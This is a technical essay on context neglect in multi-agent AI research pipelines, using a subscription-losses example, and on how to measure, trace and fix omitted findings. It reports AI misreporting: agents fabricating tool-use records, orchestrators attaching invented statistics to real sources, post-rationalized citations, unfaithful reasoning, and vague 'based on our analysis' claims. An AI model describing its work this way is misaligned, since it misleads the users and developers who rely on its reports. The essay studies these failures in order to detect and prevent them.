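People may accept such signals because checking takes effort. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) suggests that participants took citations as a quick sign of truth, so they didn't investigate further. They described checking facts more carefully when the stakes were high, mostly by web search. A manager about to cut prices may therefore be more careful than someone rating chatbot answers, but she still needs something specific to search for.

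### What an account of the work does to readers

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), people deferred more to an AI that explained its reasoning, even when they knew it lacked a key fact. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, they could see each candidate's personality-fit rating, and the researchers told them the AI could not. Participants agreed with the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

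This extra trust reduced the benefit of having the personality rating, which improved accuracy by 18.2% among participants who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2% with brief reasoning and 15.0% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning did, but this doesn't show that a short phrase like "based on our analysis" would be persuasive. Even the participants who saw no reasoning saw a message that the AI was thinking, so the experiment measured the effect of the reasoning itself, and the phrase is closer to the message.

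Explanations can also help readers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge AI answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the study's published figures:

| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (approx.) |
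|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76.0% | 55% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer was right | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are less negative than that conclusion, because the reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so small differences mean little. The result for two-sided explanations is still relevant to the subscription example, because a writer that reports the 6.8% figure without the warning about double counting gives the manager only one side.

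*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checking data an AI had extracted from documents were less likely to detect errors when they had explanations written by a language model. This task is closer to checking a business report than an exam problem is, because people could look up the right answer in a source.

### Omissions are hard to notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice that a step is missing from a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw an image with a short scenario, a model's moral judgement of it and the reasoning behind the judgement. The researchers had removed a step from some of the explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

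Participants reported an error in 39.4% of cases with an omission, compared with 69.0% for contradictions and 66.3% for invented details. They also reported one in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the 39.4% may have been lucky guesses. Participants could see the image and scenario, but the manager has only the report and would find it harder to notice a missing finding. On the other hand, a missing step in a moral argument may seem too obvious to need stating, unlike 310 duplicate accounts.

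Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", lowered the rate at which participants reported an error to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording. The difference was largest for omissions. Participants' agreement with the judgement and their stated trust barely changed. If "based on our analysis" works like confident wording, it could make readers less critical without increasing their stated trust in the report.

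More cautious wording wouldn't necessarily help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy. Li and Aral likewise found that colouring text by the model's confidence lowered trust, even when the colours marked some passages as highly certain. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied statements about certainty, such as "I am confident" and "It is not clear", but a writer can sound certain without claiming to have analysed anything.

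Losing detail can make a text seem more credible. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 AI rewrites, then showed some people the originals and others the results. Readers of the rewritten texts found them more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts. In one news article, only 34% of 26 tracked details survived. Hedged statements and percentages disappeared early, while the name of the city always survived.

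The rewritten article also had only about 50 words, down from 195, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the shorter length may alert readers to the loss. If a writer agent fills the space with general statements, the report is still the expected length and readers don't get that clue.

Some readers do notice generic text. The researchers in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) complained of shallow AI output and found it hard to know how far to trust it, even when it was accurate. They judged it against their own expertise. A manager who commissions a report because she doesn't know why customers are leaving has less knowledge to check it against.

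### When a model's account of its work is wrong

A citation can misrepresent how a model reached its answer even when the cited document supports that answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced it. A model can state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization. Some systems do it by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards.

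They tested for it with Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four words long, and added them, without any supporting facts, to other documents. When the model was run again and repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else. When the model cited an altered document, it had probably matched words instead of using evidence.

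The 57% comes from a test designed to trick one older model, so it doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. But it shows that a model can attach a source to a statement for poor reasons. If the writer in the subscription example had cited the researcher's findings after "customer retention remains a challenge", the citation would have been correct, because finding 1 supports the statement. The writer could still have produced the sentence from habit, and checking the citation alone would not reveal that.

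The reasoning that some models write before answering is not a reliable record either. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of the reasoning, not the original text. A line such as "I will now use the analyst's findings" therefore doesn't prove that the writer used them. Readers also can't easily tell when an explanation is unfaithful. In a study that Palod and colleagues describe, people who saw only one kind of explanation rated responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

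In some systems, the claimed analysis may not even have taken place. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* warns that agents can fabricate records of actions, and users often can't see whether an agent used its tools. In the subscription pipeline, the manager can't check the logs, though the developer can.

### What the developers' honesty rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models that go beyond a ban on false statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. It rules out lying, including deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also discourages deliberate vagueness and calls for the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do.

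OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly states that, by default, a model should not mislead users by saying things it knows are untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It should also be open about its own actions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour.

The writer's sentence comes close to what both sets of rules forbid. "Based on our analysis" is technically true because an analysis exists, but it implies that the analysis shaped the statement. The missing warning about double counting would materially change what the manager believes. Yet the rules against deception depend on intent, so a writer that overlooked the warning wouldn't have deceived anyone in this sense, though it would have described its work inaccurately.

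Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls performative assertions. thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives the example of playing devil's advocate, where both sides understand that the speaker may not mean what they say. A business report doesn't qualify, because the manager expects the writer to mean it.

These documents describe what the companies want from their models, but they don't show that the models comply. A pipeline may also use a model from a company with different rules.

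### False claim or stock phrase

The argument for calling the phrase dishonest is that it leads the manager to believe the statement has support from evidence that it doesn't have, and she may spend money as a result. If a human consultant had ignored the findings and written the same sentence, most clients would feel deceived. The consultant would have known that the analysis played no part.

A writer agent that uses the phrase "based on our analysis" may not know that it has ignored the earlier agents' findings. Business reports often open a conclusion this way, so a model trained on such reports can learn to include the phrase by convention, just as it learns to start a letter with "Dear". Nobody reads "Dear" as a claim of affection, but readers may well rely on a claim that someone analysed the data.

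A developer could look for signs of intent by comparing many reports. If the phrase is a habit, it should appear about as often in reports that use the findings as in reports that ignore them, and perhaps even when the writer receives no analysis. If the model uses it to hide omissions, it should appear more often when the report leaves findings out. But that pattern wouldn't prove intent, since vague text and stock phrases could also occur together in the model's training data.

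None of the studies above made this comparison. Habit is the more likely explanation in most cases, because it requires only that the model has learned how reports usually sound. Deliberate deception would require the model to represent in some way that it hadn't used the findings, and then to suggest otherwise. The people who run the pipeline are still responsible even if the model didn't intend to deceive. A company that sends the report to a client is claiming that its analysis supports the conclusions, and it can check whether that is true.

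### Harmless uses and a simple test

The phrase does no harm when the evidence comes with it. A reader who sees "Based on our analysis of customer records, 62% of lost customers were on the Basic plan" knows which data to check and what to look for. The phrase is also harmless in a summary that links each conclusion to a detailed section containing the finding. It can even help separate an inference from a reported fact, as in "Based on our analysis, slow support probably caused some of the losses, but we haven't tested this."

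A reader can tell a harmless use of such a phrase from an empty one by asking whether the sentence would still be true if the findings were reversed. The writer's sentence would still be true because it fits almost any findings about customer losses, whereas "Losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8%" would be false.

Wallat and colleagues apply a similar principle to citations: if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. A reader can apply her version of the test without access to the model or the findings, because she only has to imagine the opposite result. Changing the findings and running the writer again is a stronger test, but it requires access to the pipeline.

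The reversal test has limits. "Losses rose" passes it despite leaving out both percentages. An invented claim that losses reached 9% would also pass, because it would be false if losses had fallen. The test applies to one sentence at a time, so every sentence in a report could pass even if the report never mentioned the double counting.

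## How to measure omissions and find the agent responsible

To find omissions, a developer has to start from the upstream findings and look for each one in the final text.

### Finding recall

Finding recall is the share of upstream findings that appear in the final text with their detail intact:

finding recall = findings kept / findings the upstream agents reported

In the subscription example, the writer agent blurred four of the six findings and dropped the other two, so its recall is 0/6. If blurred mentions counted, recall would be 4/6, or 67%, but the manager would be no better informed.

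A support check works in the other direction, testing whether the evidence backs each claim in the final text. A developer who ran only this check would see a perfect score, because the findings support all three claims in the writer's sentence. Finding 1 supports the claim that retention is a challenge, finding 3 that the market is competitive, and findings 4 and 5 that service quality matters.

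The table compares that sentence with the earlier alternative of the same length: "Losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8%, though double counting may inflate this; support replies take 19 hours."

| Measure | Writer's sentence | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that pass a support check | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Findings kept | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Findings kept or blurred | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| Numbers kept | 0/9 | 3/9 |
| Names kept (Halden, Basic plan) | 0/2 | 0/2 |
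| Flagged findings kept | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Flagged findings kept or blurred | 0/1 | 1/1 |

If blurred mentions count in full, the generic sentence scores higher than the alternative, because a vague sentence can touch on many topics in a few words. The strict count correctly ranks the alternative higher, but gives it no credit for mentioning the double counting.

Separate scores for numbers, names and flagged findings show what kind of detail a writer tends to lose. Flagged findings need their own score because there are usually few of them. A report that kept findings 1 to 5 and dropped the warning would have an overall recall of 83% but a recall of zero for flagged findings.

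A program can easily search for numbers and names, but it will accept some wrong statements and miss some correct ones. It would accept "losses fell from 6.8% to 4.1%" because both numbers are there, even if they describe something else, and it would not recognize "triple the rate" as "three times the rate". Someone still has to check that each number describes the right thing.

Weights can reflect the importance of each finding:

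weighted recall = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of finding i, and c_i is 1 if the writer kept it, 0.5 if the writer blurred it and 0 if the writer dropped it. With equal weights, the two sentences tie at 2/6. If the warning has a weight of 3, findings 1 and 5 have a weight of 2, and the rest have a weight of 1, the alternative scores 4/10 and the writer's sentence 3/10. The weights are a judgement, so the developer should set them before reading any reports.

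A developer could estimate the weights from past reports written by people, if there are any. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, uses a model trained on clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include the content of each sentence in a record. It separately judges whether the new summary states that content directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. However, weights learned this way depend on what past authors usually included, so a warning could get a low weight because few earlier reports contained one like it.

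Weighting also helps separate neglect from selection. If the writer has room for only three findings, a recall of 3/6 may be the best possible score, so the developer should measure recall only over the findings that the task called for.

### Changing the findings

A finding can appear in a report even if the writer ignored its input, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. The input-swap test checks for this by changing the findings to see whether the report changes with them.

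1. Save everything the writer received, including its instructions.
2. Make a second version with the findings reversed and everything else unchanged. Losses now fall from 6.8% to 4.1%, Halden raises its prices and support gets faster. The warning has to change too, so that it refers to the new figure.
3. Run the writer at least five times on each version.
4. Count how many of the changed details appear with their new values, and check whether the conclusion has changed.

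A related comparison uses a third version of the writer's input, with the task and the writing brief but no findings. If reports written with the findings resemble those written without them, the research had little effect on the text.

| Input | Writer that uses the findings | Writer that neglects them |
|---|---|---|
| Original findings | "Losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8%" | "Customer retention remains a challenge" |
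| Reversed findings | "Losses fell from 6.8% to 4.1%" | The same sentence or a close variant |
| Halden's price cut changed from 15% to 25% | The new figure, with little other change | No change |
| Warning removed | The caveat disappears | No change |
| No findings | General text, or a statement that it has no data | The same general text as before |

The number of runs matters because a writer may use a finding only some of the time. A writer that reports a finding in half of its runs will omit it from all five runs about 3% of the time. The new values should also be about as plausible as the old ones, since models sometimes fail to use facts that contradict their training.

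A developer can make the change at different points in the pipeline. Changing the researcher's findings and rerunning every later agent tests the whole chain. If the report stays the same in that test but changes when the developer edits the writer's input directly, the findings are getting lost before they reach the writer.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a related method that doesn't need a new report. The method replaces one fact in the source, keeps the existing summary, and measures how much the replacement changes a model's likelihood of producing that summary. The likelihood should change more if the summary includes the original fact than if it omits it.

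A test of the method used 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary covered a fact and the other omitted it. With four open-weight models, the method's scores for telling them apart ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that looked only at the text scored 0.640. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the likelihoods, and after an adjustment for this the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the apparent success therefore came from sensitivity to wording. The input-swap test has the same weakness, so it's worth including a version that rewords the findings without changing their meaning. Any difference this version produces is a baseline for judging the others.

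### Tracing a bad sentence back to an agent

These tests show whether a report used the earlier agents' findings. When a report contains a claim that its sources don't support, the developer also needs to know which agent introduced it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding that agent and applies it to TrajectoryKit, NVIDIA's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, three open-source deep research systems that search the web and write long reports with citations.

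Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the input that agent received, whereas the usual evaluation compares the final report with the original web pages. They assume each agent's input is correct, so an agent that accurately repeats another agent's false statement passes the test.

For each sentence an agent wrote, an LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) goes through these steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it together, the sentence is a hallucination.
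2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these don't support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

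AI-Q's runs contained examples of all four:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A search summary said that a US Space Force office would share tracking data with other agencies, but none of the retrieved pages said so |
| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator repeated a point about financial models from a researcher's note that gave no source |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation |
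| Insufficient citations | A researcher cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, but took the share of annual income from other documents that it didn't cite |

The method traces an error in the final report back to where it began. It selects sentences whose citations don't support them and tests the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passes, the method follows the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and tests that agent. The trace stops when an agent fails or when it reaches an original document.

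In the Space Force case, the orchestrator had accurately summarised the researcher's output, and the researcher had accurately repeated the search summary. The invented claim reached the reader with citations to real articles that didn't contain it. Checking only the final report would have shown the bad citations but not where they came from.

To check the method, two graduate students each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports, and a third settled any disagreement. The method gave the same label in 76% of cases and identified the same supporting sentences in 75%. That is accurate enough to reveal a large problem, but not to rank agents whose scores differ by a few points. Errors can also build up over a longer trace. If two verdicts are each right 76% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 58% of the time.

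Hirsch and colleagues then sampled up to 10 sentences per agent from each of 20 research tasks. These are the shares of tested outputs with a mistake:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter (drafts the chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
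| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |

Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries, which combined all the documents found for a query, were the exception among the summaries.

The researcher was AI-Q's least reliable agent, but the backward trace attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. This is partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the final report. The trace also checks the orchestrator first, so if the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator therefore wouldn't necessarily remove 84.7% of the errors, but the figure helped Hirsch and colleagues choose two changes to AI-Q.

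About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, and every error traced back to the orchestrator, which repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit uses a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, which may explain its higher share of hallucinations, although the study didn't test it with a larger model. TrajectoryKit's reports still got quality scores close to those of MS-Agent.

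An invented statistic is more specific than a generic statement, but neither depends on the findings. An input-swap test would detect both, because neither would change to match the new evidence.

### Following each finding forward

The backward trace starts from sentences in the report, so it can't detect when the writer leaves out the warning about double counting.

The test can also miss generic sentences. The judge first discards sentences that don't need a citation, such as introductions, transitions and conclusions drawn from earlier text, and it might discard "customer retention remains a challenge" as one of these. If it did test that sentence, it would find support in the researcher's findings and fault only the missing citation. A report made up entirely of such sentences, each with a suitable citation, could pass every test with a finding recall of zero.

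Vague wording can also hide an error from the reader. In one AI-Q run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands that don't exist. The orchestrator reduced it to a general remark about scheduling. The remark accurately reflected the researcher's note but left out the commands, so the reader couldn't discover the error by trying them.

To locate an omission, a developer can trace each upstream finding forward through four stages:

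| Stage | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Did an upstream agent produce the finding? | The research or analysis missed it |
| Sent | Did that agent include it in its handoff? | The agent left it out or summarised it away |
| Delivered | Was it in the writer's input when the writer wrote? | The orchestrator or the framework lost it |
| Used | Does the final text state it with its detail intact? | The writer neglected it, if the task called for it |

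The stages divide finding recall into separate rates:

used / made = (sent / made) × (delivered / sent) × (used / delivered)

Suppose the upstream agents produce and send all six findings, truncation removes two, and the writer uses two of the four it receives. Recall is then 1 × 4/6 × 2/4, or 2/6. A writer that used every finding it received would raise recall only to 4/6, and recovering the other two findings would require fixing the handoff. Huang and colleagues' retention test covers a similar part of the pipeline but doesn't distinguish findings that never reached the writer from those the writer received and didn't use.

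The trace needs a log of the exact text each agent received and produced. Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software to extract this text from each system. In AI-Q, for example, the researcher's work reaches the orchestrator both in messages and in files that the orchestrator opens. A developer who checked only the messages would count some delivered findings as lost.

A forward trace shows where a finding first disappeared, but a later agent might have dropped it anyway. The developer can test this by putting the missing finding back into the writer's input and running the writer again. If the writer also ignores it, the pipeline has two faults.

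In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) use a similar repair to study how one error leads to another. They correct an early error in the record of a failed run, keep the results of all tool calls fixed, and let the model continue from there to see whether a later error disappears. Keeping the tool results fixed also matters in a research pipeline, because a new web search could return different evidence and change the report for a reason unrelated to the repair.

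### Whether an LLM judge can notice what is missing

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge. These judges are much worse at detecting missing material than added material.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes. The score is F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or names one that is still there.

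| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |

When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Scores for finding removed lines were 56.9% lower on average. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost warning may be especially hard for them to find.

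Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a missing line has no key for a query to match. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports this explanation. It also favours asking the judge about one finding at a time. "Does the report mention that the data count 310 accounts twice?" gives the judge something to look for, unlike "What is missing from this report?"

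These models are old by now, but studies from 2026 found the same weakness in other tasks. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI systems that write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. LLM judges that read both the conversation and the note scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content. For notes with a missing fact, they scored 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Rewording the judges' instructions didn't solve the problem when the judges used their normal amount of reasoning.

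Having the judge list the critical facts and then check each one separately helped. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. It also named the missing fact, so a person could verify the result quickly. A pipeline may do better if its upstream agents already report their findings as a list, because the judge then doesn't have to identify the critical facts itself.

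Expert readers may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors, unlike Park and colleagues' participants, caught omissions about as often as other errors.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models had to correct answer keys without seeing a list of possible answers. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added and restored 37.5% of the correct ones they had deleted. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, restored 10%. But the 72B model also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already complete, so part of its advantage may come from guessing more.

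Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the work of research agents. They edited one passage in the record of an agent's research, or in its final report, to introduce a known fault. A judge then scored the original and edited versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

Some of the edits removed evidence. In one record, the original listed findings about how a stimulating environment affects brain inflammation in mice, but the edited version skipped them and went straight to what remained unknown. In one report, the edit replaced a list of specific links between a UN water target and other development goals with a remark about "broad interconnectedness", much as the writer in the subscription example replaced findings with a generic statement.

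The table gives success rates for the groups of faults that include omitted evidence:

| Judge | Research record: omitted or invented evidence | Report: omitted, invented or wrongly cited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.1% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 19.7% | 51.8% |

A judge that gave both versions the same score counted as failing, so a success rate below 50% may mean that it often missed the edit, not that it usually preferred the faulty version. Judges did better when they scored one passage at a time, which raised GPT-5.4's success rate across all kinds of fault from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Wang and colleagues found that omitted evidence was among the faults this approach helped to reveal.

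Judges also disagree about how to classify failures. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave three judges the same answers from multi-agent systems, along with the same correct answers and definitions of failure. When one system replied that its tools couldn't answer a question about an Indian politician, GPT-OSS-120B called the reply an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it a factual error. Missing or insufficiently specific output made up 47.6% of failures in the study overall, but another judge might have classified the failures differently. A developer comparing two versions of a pipeline should therefore use the same judge for both.

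Before relying on a judge, the developer can test it on reports from the same pipeline. She takes reports that contain a certain finding, deletes it from some of them, and counts how often the judge reports it missing in each group. The results also allow a correction to the judge's later counts:

true share ≈ (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the rates from the medical notes, a judge that flagged 8% of reports would imply that about 24% had an omission.

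## How to keep findings in the final text

The fix depends on where a finding was lost when you trace it forward through the pipeline. Telling the writer agent to use every finding won't restore a warning that the analyst never sent. If the writer received the warning but left it out, improving how findings pass between agents won't help.

| Where the trace breaks | Remedies to try |
|---|---|
| An upstream agent didn't send the finding | Handoffs as lists, questions to the upstream agent |
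| The finding didn't reach the writer | Source extracts, an added link, fewer handoffs |
| The writer had the finding and didn't use it | Writing by section, a coverage check with revision |

These remedies change the pipeline around the model, so they also work with commercial models that don't expose the token probabilities required for context-aware decoding.

### Handoffs as lists of findings

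Upstream agents usually hand over prose, which the next agent can shorten or soften without leaving a visible gap. In a list, each finding has its own row, so a program can count the rows and notice when one is missing. The six findings from the subscription example could look like this, with invented sources:

| ID | Finding | Value | Source | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Customer losses in a quarter | 4.1% to 6.8% | Customer records | Always state with F6 |
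| F2 | Share of lost customers on the Basic plan | 62% | Customer records | |
| F3 | Halden's price cut | 15%, 3 April | Halden's price page | |
| F4 | Support response time | 5 to 19 hours | Support log | |
| F5 | Departure rate of customers who waited over 12 hours | 3 times the rest | Support log, customer records | |
| F6 | Accounts that the data count twice | 310 | Analyst's check of customer records | Caution: 6.8% in F1 may be too high |

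The framework can copy these rows to the writer unchanged, so no model paraphrases the values along the way. The source column shows a checker where to look. The flags state what the writer has to do because, in the experiment on softened warnings, warnings stayed stronger when they included an instruction.

The evidence on lists is indirect and partly unfavourable. In Liu's text games, keeping a ledger slightly lowered the score, but each agent in the chain rewrote the ledger in at most 300 characters. A list that agents can add to but not rewrite might do better, though Liu didn't test one.

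In *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe AlphaAgent, a working system that searches papers on metals and writes reports about them. Its search step must hand off a record in a fixed format, containing the original question, the rewritten query, the selected passages, the paper references and a verdict on whether the evidence is sufficient. Later steps can use only this record to answer the question or choose papers for a report. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much the record contributes on its own.

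A list takes more tokens than a short summary. It can also separate findings that belong together, so F1 and F6 refer to each other. A conclusion that combines several findings needs its own row, as F5 has, or it will disappear along with the analyst's prose.

### Source extracts and a rule against uncited information

In AI-Q, the researcher's notes were the least reliable text and the copied extracts were the most reliable, so Hirsch and colleagues tried replacing the notes given to the orchestrator with extracts from the pages the notes cited. In a separate test, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. They ran each version on 50 research requests.

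| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction against uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support, and citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. The figures after ± are standard errors. Average recall was about five points higher with each change, which isn't much more than the standard error of each score. If the versions had run on unrelated requests, the standard error of the difference for the extracts would be about 5.7 points, larger than the gain. Using the same requests probably makes the comparison more precise, but the averages alone don't establish that recall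 rose. The 6.5-point gain in precision from the extracts is more convincing.

Neither score measures omissions. Citation recall covers only the claims the report makes, so a writer can raise it by dropping a claim that lacks a source. The instruction to avoid uncited information could make context neglect worse. The warning about double counting came from the analyst's check, not from a web page, so a writer following that instruction might leave it out. Listing a source for F6 removes that reason to omit it.

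The instruction also reduced the share of the orchestrator's errors that were citation mistakes from 70% to 60%, so hallucinations made up a larger share.

Extracts are longer than notes, so they surround each finding with more text. They also can't contain a comparison that appears in no single source. Finding 5 combines the support log with the customer records, so a writer that received only extracts would have to discover the link itself. Attaching a short extract to each finding is therefore safer than replacing the findings with extracts.

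### Writing one section at a time

WebWeaver (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a deep research system that divides the writing as well as the research. A planner agent builds an outline that links each section to the evidence it needs. A writer agent then drafts the report section by section, retrieving only the evidence for the current section.

Writing the report one section at a time reduces the amount of text around each finding and the number of demands on the writer. With forty findings spread over five sections, the writer handles about eight at a time. Suppose this raises its chance of keeping each finding from 98% to 99.5%. If the losses are independent, its chance of keeping all forty rises from 45% to 82%.

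Dividing the report into chapters isn't enough to make the text reliable. MS-Agent's reporter also drafts one chapter at a time, yet it is error-prone, and Hirsch and colleagues classified 78% of its mistakes as hallucinations. The reporter runs on GPT-5 mini, while the orchestrator runs on the larger GPT-5. The smaller model may explain more of the reporter's errors than the division into chapters does.

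An outline can also separate a finding from a warning about it. It might put F1 under "Customer losses" and F6 under "Data quality", so the writer would state the 6.8% figure from F1 without seeing the warning in F6. Planners won't reliably prevent this, since the models in *PerspectiveGap* often left shared background out of the instructions for roles that needed it. A program can prevent it by following the flag in F1 and adding F6 to every section that receives F1.

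The introduction and conclusion can also lose findings, because a model usually writes them from the finished sections. AlphaAgent, for example, writes its summary across several papers from the finished reports and the original search answer, without reopening the papers. If a section states a finding vaguely, the model can't recover the detail. A writer drafting a conclusion should have the list of findings as well as the sections.

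### A coverage check before release

A coverage check compares the draft with the findings and returns the draft for revision if any are missing. It can catch neglect whatever the cause.

AlphaAgent runs a related check before it releases a report on a single paper. It confirms that the required fields contain text, that the draft includes key results and notes on the limits of the evidence, and that the planned figures and tables match the available material. It also rejects duplicated template prose. If a draft fails, the agent rewrites the invalid fields and keeps the rest.

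The rule against template prose applies only to generic statements that are repeated, so "Service quality matters" could appear once under key results and pass. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the check improves reports. Experts rated AlphaAgent's answers to 20 difficult questions at 4.66 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.67 for a simpler system with the same model and documents, but those answers came from the search step, not the reports.

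A stricter check would require each finding ID to match a sentence in the draft or an entry in a list of deliberate omissions. An LLM judge can then look for one finding at a time.

Revision can remove findings as well as restore them. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models write and revise reports on 50 research tasks, using LangChain's Open Deep Research. Experts had written a checklist for each task. In one condition, the model reviewed its own report without being told what was wrong. In the other, it received guidance from another model, based on the checklist results, about gaps in its research. The guided reports then went through a second round.

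| Model | First report | After own review | After one guided revision | After two guided revisions | Met criteria lost in second guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 9.0% |

When the models reviewed their own work, their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 199 new criteria but stopped meeting 198 it had met before. An instruction such as "check that you used all the findings" is therefore a poor substitute for a check that names the missing findings.

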